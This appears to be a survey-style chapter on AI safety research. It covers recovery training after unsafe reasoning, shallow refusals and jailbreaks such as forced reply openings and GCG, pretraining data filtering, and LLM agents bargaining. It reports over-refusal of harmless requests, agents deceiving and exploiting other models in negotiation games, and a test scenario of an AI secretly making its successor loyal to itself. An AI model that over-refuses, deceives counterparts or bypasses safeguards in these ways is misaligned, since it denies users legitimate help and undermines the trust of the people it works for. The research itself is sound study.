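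With this training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time when started from flawed reasoning, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its safety on disguised harmful requests without planted reasoning also rose from 72.9% to 88.8%. In a test that restored the flawed reasoning after the model had recovered, it still scored 97.4% in the third round, while the ordinarily trained model fell to 69.7%.

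Peng and colleagues also tried planting good reasoning, which made the model less safe than planting nothing. Apparently the model could earn the reward by following the reasoning it was given, so it never had to correct any. This is unusually direct evidence that well-behaved examples can leave a skill untrained. But when every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning, the model didn't learn to begin safely by itself, and it was less safe and less helpful than when trained on a mixture. They settled on planting reasoning in half of the examples.

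*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to DAgger by collecting the model's own mistakes. During training, a separate guard model checks the model's reasoning and marks the point where it becomes unsafe. The method saves the text up to that point, later has the model continue from there, and rewards it if the final answer is safe. Unlike DAgger, the method has no expert to show the model what to write, and it discards the oldest mistakes when its store is full so that training stays close to the current model's mistakes.

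Saving mistakes partly makes up for their rarity, because the model can practise several times from a bad start that occurred only once. The models in these experiments also made many mistakes at the beginning, so there were some to save. The table gives results for one of these models, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
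|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.1% | 48.1% | 91.2% |
| Copying safe reasoning (STAR-1) | 98.1% | 75.0% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 70.5% | 95.2% |
| Bad starts from another model (RECAP) | 95.8% | 74.9% | 94.0% |
| Bad starts from the model itself (Self-ReSET) | 97.5% | 91.3% | 96.4% |

The version trained only on well-behaved reasoning did best on plain harmful requests but did much worse when users disguised what they wanted. It also refused over a quarter of the harmless requests. Self-ReSET was far better on disguised requests, although its advantage depended on the model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Self-ReSET scored 94.6% on disguised requests and RECAP scored 93.0%.

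Even Self-ReSET did poorly when the reasoning turned harmful gradually. It produced safe answers in only 23.5% of these cases with the 7-billion-parameter model and 37% with the Llama model. No other method in the comparison exceeded 10.5%. A model can't begin to recover until it detects that its reply has gone wrong, and gradual changes are harder to detect.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

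A model may have the information it needs to recognise a harmful request and still comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied three code-writing models after further training on harmful examples had made them comply with over 96% of harmful requests on one test. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity at the end of the request, before the reply began, could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

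*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, in which a classifier that could distinguish harmful requests at the start of a reply did little better than chance after the reply had begun to go wrong. The two findings are compatible because they concern different moments. The classifier's later failure doesn't prove that the information had disappeared, since the model might have begun to store it in a form the classifier couldn't read.

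Tian and colleagues also found that a model can be very likely to begin with a refusal and still give a harmful reply. For 32 requests, one of the damaged models had a probability above 0.9 of starting its reply with a refusal, but 22 of the replies went on to include harmful content. This goes further than Qi and colleagues' result because these replies became harmful even though they began with a refusal.

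SafeHold is a remedy meant for companies that let customers retrain a model. During retraining, it keeps the model's first-token predictions close to the original ones and also trains the model on complete refusals. This reduced harmful replies by an average of 72 percentage points compared with unprotected retraining. The two parts together worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

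*ShallowDefend* instead trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to reply. The difference between the model's safe and unsafe versions is then spread across this assessment and is greatest around the decision. The defence no longer depends entirely on the opening words, so a bad opening should do less damage.

Other researchers change the text a model reads before refusal training even starts, as in Safety Reflection Pretraining.

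### Hostile users in long conversations

Most of these experiments use a single request, but a real user, unlike a careless driver or a recorded attack, can adapt after a refusal and try again. Earlier turns remain part of the model's input, so the user can gradually lead the model into situations that its training never covered.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI credits new training techniques with making Astra significantly harder to manipulate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. In OpenAI's own test on a set of adversarial requests for help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

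The remaining 8.5% still matters if a user is persistent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a skilled attacker learns from failures. However, OpenAI has trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users it has flagged as high risk, and OpenAI monitors more of their activity.

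Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that in long conversations, the model tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier than previous models had, much as a defensive driver slows down early. Its overall performance was about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

Newer models don't always do better. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its own website improved the results. The earlier card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also recorded some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely addressed by changing those instructions.

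These results describe finished products with several layers of protection, and each company chooses its own tests. They show that resistance to hostile users can improve a great deal from one model to the next, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from teaching models to recover.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also avoid harmful replies by over-refusing, which means declining harmless requests, often because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The car that avoided every collision by staying almost 600 metres behind the one in front was overcautious in the same way.

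Training data can also cause this failure. If every request that mentions poison ends in a refusal, nothing in the data teaches a model to distinguish a would-be poisoner from a worried parent. The data needs to include both, with different responses. RECAP therefore includes harmless requests that begin with overly cautious reasoning. Among Peng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score for helpfulness on harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 90.4% to 78.0%, while RECAP raised it to 91.9%. Their larger model scored 96.8% with both methods, so the extra examples don't always make a difference.

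Recent commercial models seem to refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe. OpenAI reports that Astra gives safer replies than Sol to difficult requests and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, while its rate of harmless replies to harmful requests stayed high.

But a model that rarely over-refuses can still frustrate users if a separate safeguard blocks its answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced the blocks on biology questions in Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic continued to block questions in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for research or an attack.

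When a biologist and an attacker send exactly the same question, a model cannot learn to distinguish them by the wording. Anthropic addresses this partly by checking who is asking. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

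## Removing harmful text from what a language model reads

Before refusal training begins, a language model learns to imitate billions or trillions of tokens of text, most of them from the web, in a stage called pretraining. This is imitation learning with millions of demonstrators, many of whom behave badly. Unlike the model in the junction example, which copied only the careful driver, a language model copies all of them, so it learns to produce insults as well as replies to them. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to filter web text than to filter traffic recordings, and most do.

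The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The original version of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, left out every page that contained a word on such a list, which would exclude a page that quotes a slur to condemn it. Other filters use a classifier to score each document and discard those above a threshold. Jigsaw's Perspective tool, for example, scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, meaning obscene, insulting or threatening. Its documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, so two developers using the same tool can get very different training data.

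For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on versions of C4 filtered at different toxicity thresholds. A threshold of 0.95 removed about 2% of the text, and a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%. Models trained on heavily filtered text were less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at identifying it, even after further training on labelled examples. The models that identified it best were trained on text from an inverse filter, which discarded the least toxic documents.

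The strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%, perhaps partly because it left less text to learn from. Having less text is a less convincing explanation for the weaker identification, because identification improved even when a separate filter for low-quality writing removed about half of C4.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

Longpre and colleagues mainly studied the effects of pretraining, but developers usually train a model further before releasing it. A model that starts out more toxic might be easier to correct at that stage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo-1B, a small open model. They trained it on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules and much abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in five-point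 steps, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each mixture twice.

The more 4chan text a model's training data contained, the better the model detected toxic statements in a yes-or-no test. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, hardly changed. Accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text in the training data, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

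The researchers also looked for the concept of toxicity inside the models. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that each pick out information from earlier in the text. For each head, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using only that head's activity. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The difference was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which the next experiment relied on.

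In that experiment, the researchers steered the models during text generation by shifting the activity of 30 of the most accurate heads away from the direction associated with toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. The toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, are for replies to prompts from Toxigen, a set of harmless and hateful statements about minorities. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the treatment has damaged the model's general ability.

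| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic, as anyone who filters would expect. With steering, it was much less toxic. The fairest comparison is between treatments that do similar damage. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave almost the same loss, but the clean model's toxicity score was 19.82 and the 4chan model's was 8.19. Getting the score down to 2.63 raised the loss substantially, from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like going from a choice among 14 equally likely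 tokens to a choice among 25.

The benefit grew until 4chan made up about 10% of the text. Beyond that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the right share for their own models by experiment, and they don't recommend a share near 25%.

The benefit of the 4chan text also depended on the later training. With supervised fine-tuning, a 10% share of 4chan text lowered the toxicity score only from 39.27 to 37.62. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one, it lowered the score from 38.86 to 27.45. Learning what toxic text looks like may help a model more when its later training includes worse replies to avoid.

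Training on 4chan text did not by itself make the model more resistant to attacks. The researchers used GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. It worked for 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. With only 200 requests, the gap between the steered models could be due to chance.

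### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on too little toxic text stores the concept of toxicity in a direction that it also uses for other things. A network represents many more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

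$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if this direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if another concept's direction lies along the same line.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the directions for toxicity and medical terms have an overlap of 0.9. Moving the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 9 units away from medical terms, so the model may start to write strangely about illness. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units, so the researchers can steer much harder before the model's other writing gets worse.

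To see whether rarity causes entanglement, the researchers trained a tiny network with a four-dimensional internal space on 12 patterns from three sources of artificial sequences. Twelve directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions, and the lowest possible average entanglement is 0.43. They then made one source scarcer than the other two. When sequences from that source were very rare, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As the sequences became more common, the entanglement of its patterns fell sharply towards the others' level of about 0.8.

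The researchers measured entanglement directly only in this tiny network. The more accurate heads and the smaller side effects of steering in Olmo-1B fit the same explanation but don't prove it, and the explanation doesn't account for the benefit peaking at 10%. If the explanation is right, a toxicity filter not only removes examples of bad behaviour but also makes the concept of toxicity harder for later training to isolate.

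### Harmful answers from safe facts

A filter may also fail to remove the ability it targets. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, studied this in an invented world called MedSafetyWorld, where they could control every fact a model read. It contains 10,000 imaginary drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some harmless and some harmful. The training sentences are of four kinds:

- **From a drug to a harmless outcome:** drug A leads to lower blood pressure.
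- **From a drug to a harmful outcome:** drug B leads to heart failure.
- **From a harmless outcome to a drug:** to lower blood pressure, use drug A.
- **From a harmful outcome to a drug:** to cause heart failure, use drug B.

Only the last kind counts as harmful, because a poisoner could learn from it what to use. The second kind is an ordinary side-effect warning that patients need.

The researchers trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of this text. After refusal training, all the models refused direct questions about how to cause a harmful outcome. The researchers then tried to get past these refusals in two ways. They either wrote the start of the model's reply, using the word "The" or a marker that declared the exchange safe, or trained the model further on harmless questions. They counted a reply as a failure only if it named a drug that caused the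 harm in this world.

| Version | Change to the pretraining text | Failures with a forced opening | Failures after further harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes sentences from a harmful outcome to a drug | 30.60% | 43.20% |
| Stricter filtering | Removes every sentence about a harmful outcome | Near zero | Near zero |
| Rewriting | Turns the harmful sentences into warnings | 43.00% | 62.00% |
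| Safety reflections | Filters, then adds regular safety labels | 7.60% | 2.20% |

The filtered model had never read a sentence in pretraining that went from a harmful outcome to a drug, yet it named the right drug in almost a third of the forced replies. It could work out the answer from the text the filter had kept, which still said that drug B leads to heart failure. That text also contained many harmless examples of going from an outcome to a drug, from which the model could learn to reverse a fact. Reversing the fact about drug B gives the answer a poisoner wants. None of these sentences is dangerous on its own, so a filter that checks sentences one at a time would keep them all.

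Rewriting did worse than simple filtering, probably because a warning that drug B is a dangerous way to cause heart failure still links the drug to that effect. Stricter filtering worked because it removed the fact, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Part of that loss was unavoidable because some questions were about side effects that the model's pretraining no longer covered. The model with safety reflections scored 75.00%.

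### A safety label every hundred words

Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in the last row of the table, divides each document into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, a separate classifier adds a short label for whether the passage is safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contains. An unsafe label comes with a marker that ends the document. The model learns to predict the labels along with the text, so when it writes, it tends to label each passage it has just produced and stop if the label is unsafe.

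Li, Tang and colleagues also tried this on real text, with 1.7-billion-parameter models each trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used labels in pretraining, later training, both or neither. The table shows how often each model complied after the researchers wrote the first 20 characters of a harmful reply.

| Labels in pretraining | Labels in later training | Harmful compliance |
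|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.24% |
| Yes | No | 65.45% |
| No | Yes | 17.68% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.47% |

Labels used only in pretraining made no difference to the finished model. Before any later training, they had reduced harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92% on another test, so ordinary fine-tuning apparently removed this effect. Most of the protection came from labels in later training, which work much like safety recovery examples, and labels in pretraining strengthened it. Labels in pretraining also helped the model recognize unsafe replies. The model trained with labels throughout identified 91.22% of them, compared with 80.35% for the model trained with labels only in the later stage, although it also raised slightly more false alarms.

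The method works best when the developer controls how customers retrain the model. After further training on harmful examples, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests if the developer mixed in a few of its own examples and prompted the model to start with a safety label. Without those two measures, which anyone who downloads a model can leave out, the rate was 79.5%.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

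In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with several ways of replacing what a filter removes. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After some refusal training, all the models looked almost perfectly safe. Differences appeared only when they trained the models a little further on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety.

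| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons based on the same text | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think the model didn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen any. But the safest text is also a narrower selection, which may have weakened the model in other ways, and the difference was only five points. Replacing harmful text with rewritten versions produced a clearer improvement. One rewritten page turns the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong, so the page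 presents the event together with a decent response to it.

The researchers lowered the rate further, to about 8%, by scattering a warning marker through harmful passages in pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure looks one token ahead and drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Using the marker only in later training left the rate at about 30%.

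Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But when Li, Tang and colleagues tested the released model, SafeLM, it was helpful on 88.66% of everyday requests, compared with 93.67% for a model without safety pretraining. SafeLM declined, for instance, to help advertise a new kind of nappy.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked the same question about text describing AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The web has many such stories and articles, and a model that takes on the role of an AI assistant might copy the systems they describe. The researchers pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described AI systems behaving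 badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them tempting but wrong. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers held out the rest, which had no matching documents.

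| Pretraining text | Wrong choices, matching questions | Wrong choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the first and third models had little overall preference. Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even with the bad ones left in. The difference lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made the wrong choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text.

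Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then decides against it. The filtered model had hardly read about AI in high-stakes situations. Compared with the model that read the good examples, it was like a driving agent trained on recordings of calm roads instead of recordings of a good driver in trouble. We can't tell from the four models how much it matters that the AI in the examples weighs the bad option, because the added documents also gave the model far more descriptions of well-behaved AI in general.

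After later training, the model first trained on extra stories of bad AI also made fewer wrong choices than the model first trained on ordinary text. This resembles the 4chan result, where bad examples made later correction easier. It did not hold in every version of the experiment, since bad examples added near the end of pretraining could still do lasting harm.

Good examples seem to work even when they are added late. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of its base training made the wrong choice 15.2% of the time after later training, close to the 13.2% for a model that saw them throughout. A developer could therefore try this without pretraining a new model, though scores on general tests would fall by two to four percentage points. But the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task, and models of this size can't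 manage long tasks.

### When filtering works

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from work on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of technical keywords. In one version, a classifier then selected which flagged documents to discard from the final stage of pretraining. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage.

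The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the dangerous material and about as well on everything else. They did not match the unfiltered model on the dangerous material even after an attacker retrained them on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 steps. Earlier defences, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, whereas harmless training often weakens a model's refusals.

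This protection has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined group could get enough computing power, although suitable text might be expensive to collect. The filtered models could also still read and reason about dangerous information that someone gave them, so they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that their filter succeeded where filters for toxicity and general harmfulness had disappointed because filtering works for knowledge but not for conduct. Under this hypothesis, a model can't easily guess a fact about a virus if it hasn't read the few documents that contain it, because the fact is precise. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no particular fact, so a model could still learn it from the ordinary language left after a filter removes the worst examples.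 The researchers also retested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

The distinction helps explain some results that otherwise seem to conflict. Rewriting harmful text helped Maini and colleagues but did badly in MedSafetyWorld. Maini and colleagues measured conduct, namely whether a model went along with a harmful request, and a thoughtful rewrite sets a better example. In MedSafetyWorld, a model failed if it named the right drug, and rewriting kept that fact in the text. The simple filter in MedSafetyWorld also left the facts in place, while the stricter one removed them, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter did. Their filter did less damage because advanced virology is a small and fairly separate part of what people write, whereas side effects are part of ordinary medicine.

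Removing text can change a model's conduct as well as its knowledge. In Tice and colleagues' test, removing discussion of AI reduced wrong choices from 45% to 31%. Perhaps a model learns the role of an AI assistant from a limited set of documents, unlike rudeness, which turns up everywhere.

### Recognition, response or neither

If a model has never read about a dangerous subject, it might not recognise a request about it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two filters. One removed whole documents about medicine, and the other removed only the medical words and phrases inside documents. The second was much more thorough for the same damage to related subjects such as biology. The largest model trained with the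 second filter predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Even so, a simple classifier could distinguish medical tokens from others using the filtered models' internal activity almost as well as it could using an unfiltered model's. The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had individual words removed learned this best. It refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model whose training data had whole documents removed learned it badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

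Rathi and Radford think the successful model was separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because most abuse uses common words in a hostile way. Training on clean text exposes a model to those words but not to examples of their hostile use. This would explain why toxicity filters weaken recognition of toxic text, while a medical filter barely affects recognition of medical text.

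Toxicity filters only partly reduce a model's ability to recognize toxic text. The probes in the clean version of Olmo-1B were only about one percentage point less accurate on average, and the model could still follow an instruction to be more respectful. How a model responds to a harmful request depends mostly on later training. In both MedSafetyWorld and *Safety Pretraining*, models that had read only filtered text learned to refuse direct requests as well as the others did, but their refusals failed when the opening of their response was forced or after some unrelated training.

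Filtered models may also lose finer distinctions. In models trained without medical text, Rathi and Radford's classifiers were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, although they could identify both as medical. Such a model can refuse all medical questions, but it would have trouble refusing a poisoner while answering a worried parent, because both ask about topics missing from its training data.

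## Language-model agents facing selfish or manipulative counterparts

Companies now use language models as agents that buy, sell and bargain for someone else, often with counterparts who would gain from misleading them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is of little use against a customer who wants an undeserved discount, because the request isn't dangerous.

None of these agents learned only from well-behaved demonstrators. Their pretraining text must have included plenty of haggling, fraud and betrayal, and developers then trained them further with both examples and rewards. If such an agent is easy to exploit, it is probably not because it has never read about cheating.

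### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training models for games in which selfishness is rewarded in the short run. The simplest was the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's points, then the second's.

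| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

Repeating the game lets players respond to each other's earlier moves. One well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. Against someone who always defects, a tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first round and then defects too, finishing with 9 points, whereas a player who always cooperated would finish with none.

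The researchers labelled the moves A and B and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read about it. They also designed a richer game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each sends the other a message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

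Two honest players who always give the coins to whoever values them more will average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points.

### Three ways to train a player

All three training methods used reinforcement learning, with two agents playing each other. The first rewarded each agent for its own points, and the second rewarded both for their combined points. The third, Advantage Alignment, also started from each agent's own points but accounted for how its actions would affect the other agent's later actions.

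Training agents to maximize their own points made them selfish in all the games and model families tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models earned more than constant defectors at first. As training went on, they drifted towards defection and lost any cooperative habits they had started with.

Advantage Alignment changes how strongly training reinforces each action. In round $t$, the strength for agent 1 is

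$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1.$$

$A_t^1$ is agent 1's advantage, or how much better than usual things turned out for it after this action. $A_t^2$ is the same for agent 2. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds, and $\gamma$ makes recent rounds count more. The weight $\beta$ controls how much the second term matters, and setting it to zero gives ordinary selfish training.

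For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing well and the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training encourages the move. If agent 1 has been doing badly and the sum is −2, the total is −3.7, so training discourages it. Over many games, the agent learns to be generous when it has been doing well and to hold back otherwise.

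This calculation needs both players' rewards during training, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would see. In about half of its training games, the agent played against earlier versions of itself, which gave it more varied opponents.

### Who exploits whom

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agent cooperated with copies of itself and with a program that always cooperated. It lost the first round against a program that always defected, and then defected too.

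A simple program can't play Trust-and-Split because players have to talk. The researchers therefore used agents trained to maximize their own points as the selfish players and agents trained to maximize combined points as the cooperators. The table gives average points per round.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
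| Combined points | Combined points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Combined points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents trained for combined points did almost perfectly together, but they lost nearly two thirds of their points when they met a selfish agent. They had trained only with other cooperators, which could explain the loss, but the reward they trained on also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 6 points between them, one cooperator and one defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2. An agent trained to maximise the total should therefore cooperate even with a player who keeps defecting, unless punishment would change that player's behaviour. Meeting more defectors in training might not have taught these agents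 to defend themselves. The experiment shows that they were exploitable, but not whether this was because they had no experience with defectors or because their reward gave them no reason to resist.

Advantage Alignment agents lost very little against selfish players, earning 26.2 points where a selfish agent in the same position earned 27.5. The results were similar in a game where players divided hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Against a player who always asked for everything, they earned 82.0 points, compared with 68.3 for a program that always cooperated.

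However, the method was unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in selfish play, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo, a model from a different family, failed. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### The same training with different partners

The researchers also trained new agents against partners that could no longer learn. Each new agent started from the same model and was rewarded only for its own points.

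When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One trick was to claim that scissors beat rock, so that the agent seemed to have the winning hand. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic. It presumably had the knowledge to spot the lie, but it didn't check. The researchers had set it to a low level of reasoning, so it might have done better at a higher one. Similar tricks also worked on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, in a single training run.

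When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because its partner punished selfishness. This is a tougher test than playing against existing opponents, since the new agent could look for weaknesses in its partner. The regret gap in the route-advice problem also concerns how much a counterpart can gain by not cooperating. Piche and colleagues tested this only by experiment and offer no guarantee that a cleverer opponent would fail to exploit the Advantage Alignment agent.

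### Bargaining in a game of conquest

Real negotiations usually involve more than two choices, and negotiators may break their promises. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such negotiations with a four-player game based on the board game Risk. Players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. They can bargain in private and send troops to help one another, but their deals aren't binding.

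Forty people played 82 games, each against three language-model agents. The researchers then ran the same starting positions with agents only, drawn from six models of varying ability. People won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the agents that took their places.

The agents were more agreeable bargainers than humans. They closed 67.6% of their deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for humans, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in promised help was much clearer. Agents promised troops to an opponent about 38 times per 100 deals, compared with about six times for humans.

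The paper describes humans as significantly less reliable partners, but its evidence is mixed. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements and the agents kept 70.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than the humans. The agents' private reasoning also showed that they had tried to deceive the other side in about a fifth of their negotiations.

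Gemini 3.1 Pro was agreeable but still won 44.6% of its games, about the same share as the humans. It closed 79.8% of its deals without a counteroffer and promised even more troops than the average agent.

The researchers next changed how one agent in each game negotiated, using 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Games won | Effect on its bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
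| No negotiation | 12.3% | No deals |
| Told to propose more favourable deals | 30.9% | Deals closed without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5% |
| Told to seek more troops from opponents | 30.9% | Promises of troops received nearly doubled |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0% of negotiations |

A sentence or two of instruction made an agent bargain harder without further training, so the agents could already do this but didn't by default. The kart in Super Tux Kart had a different problem, because it lacked recovery behaviour that no instruction could have produced.

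Telling the agent to deceive produced the increase from 22.2% to 32.7% and also made it break more promises. The increase shows that other language-model agents were easy to exploit, but it provides little evidence about how to protect them. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test whether warning the opponents about deception would have helped.

### A shop that couldn't say no

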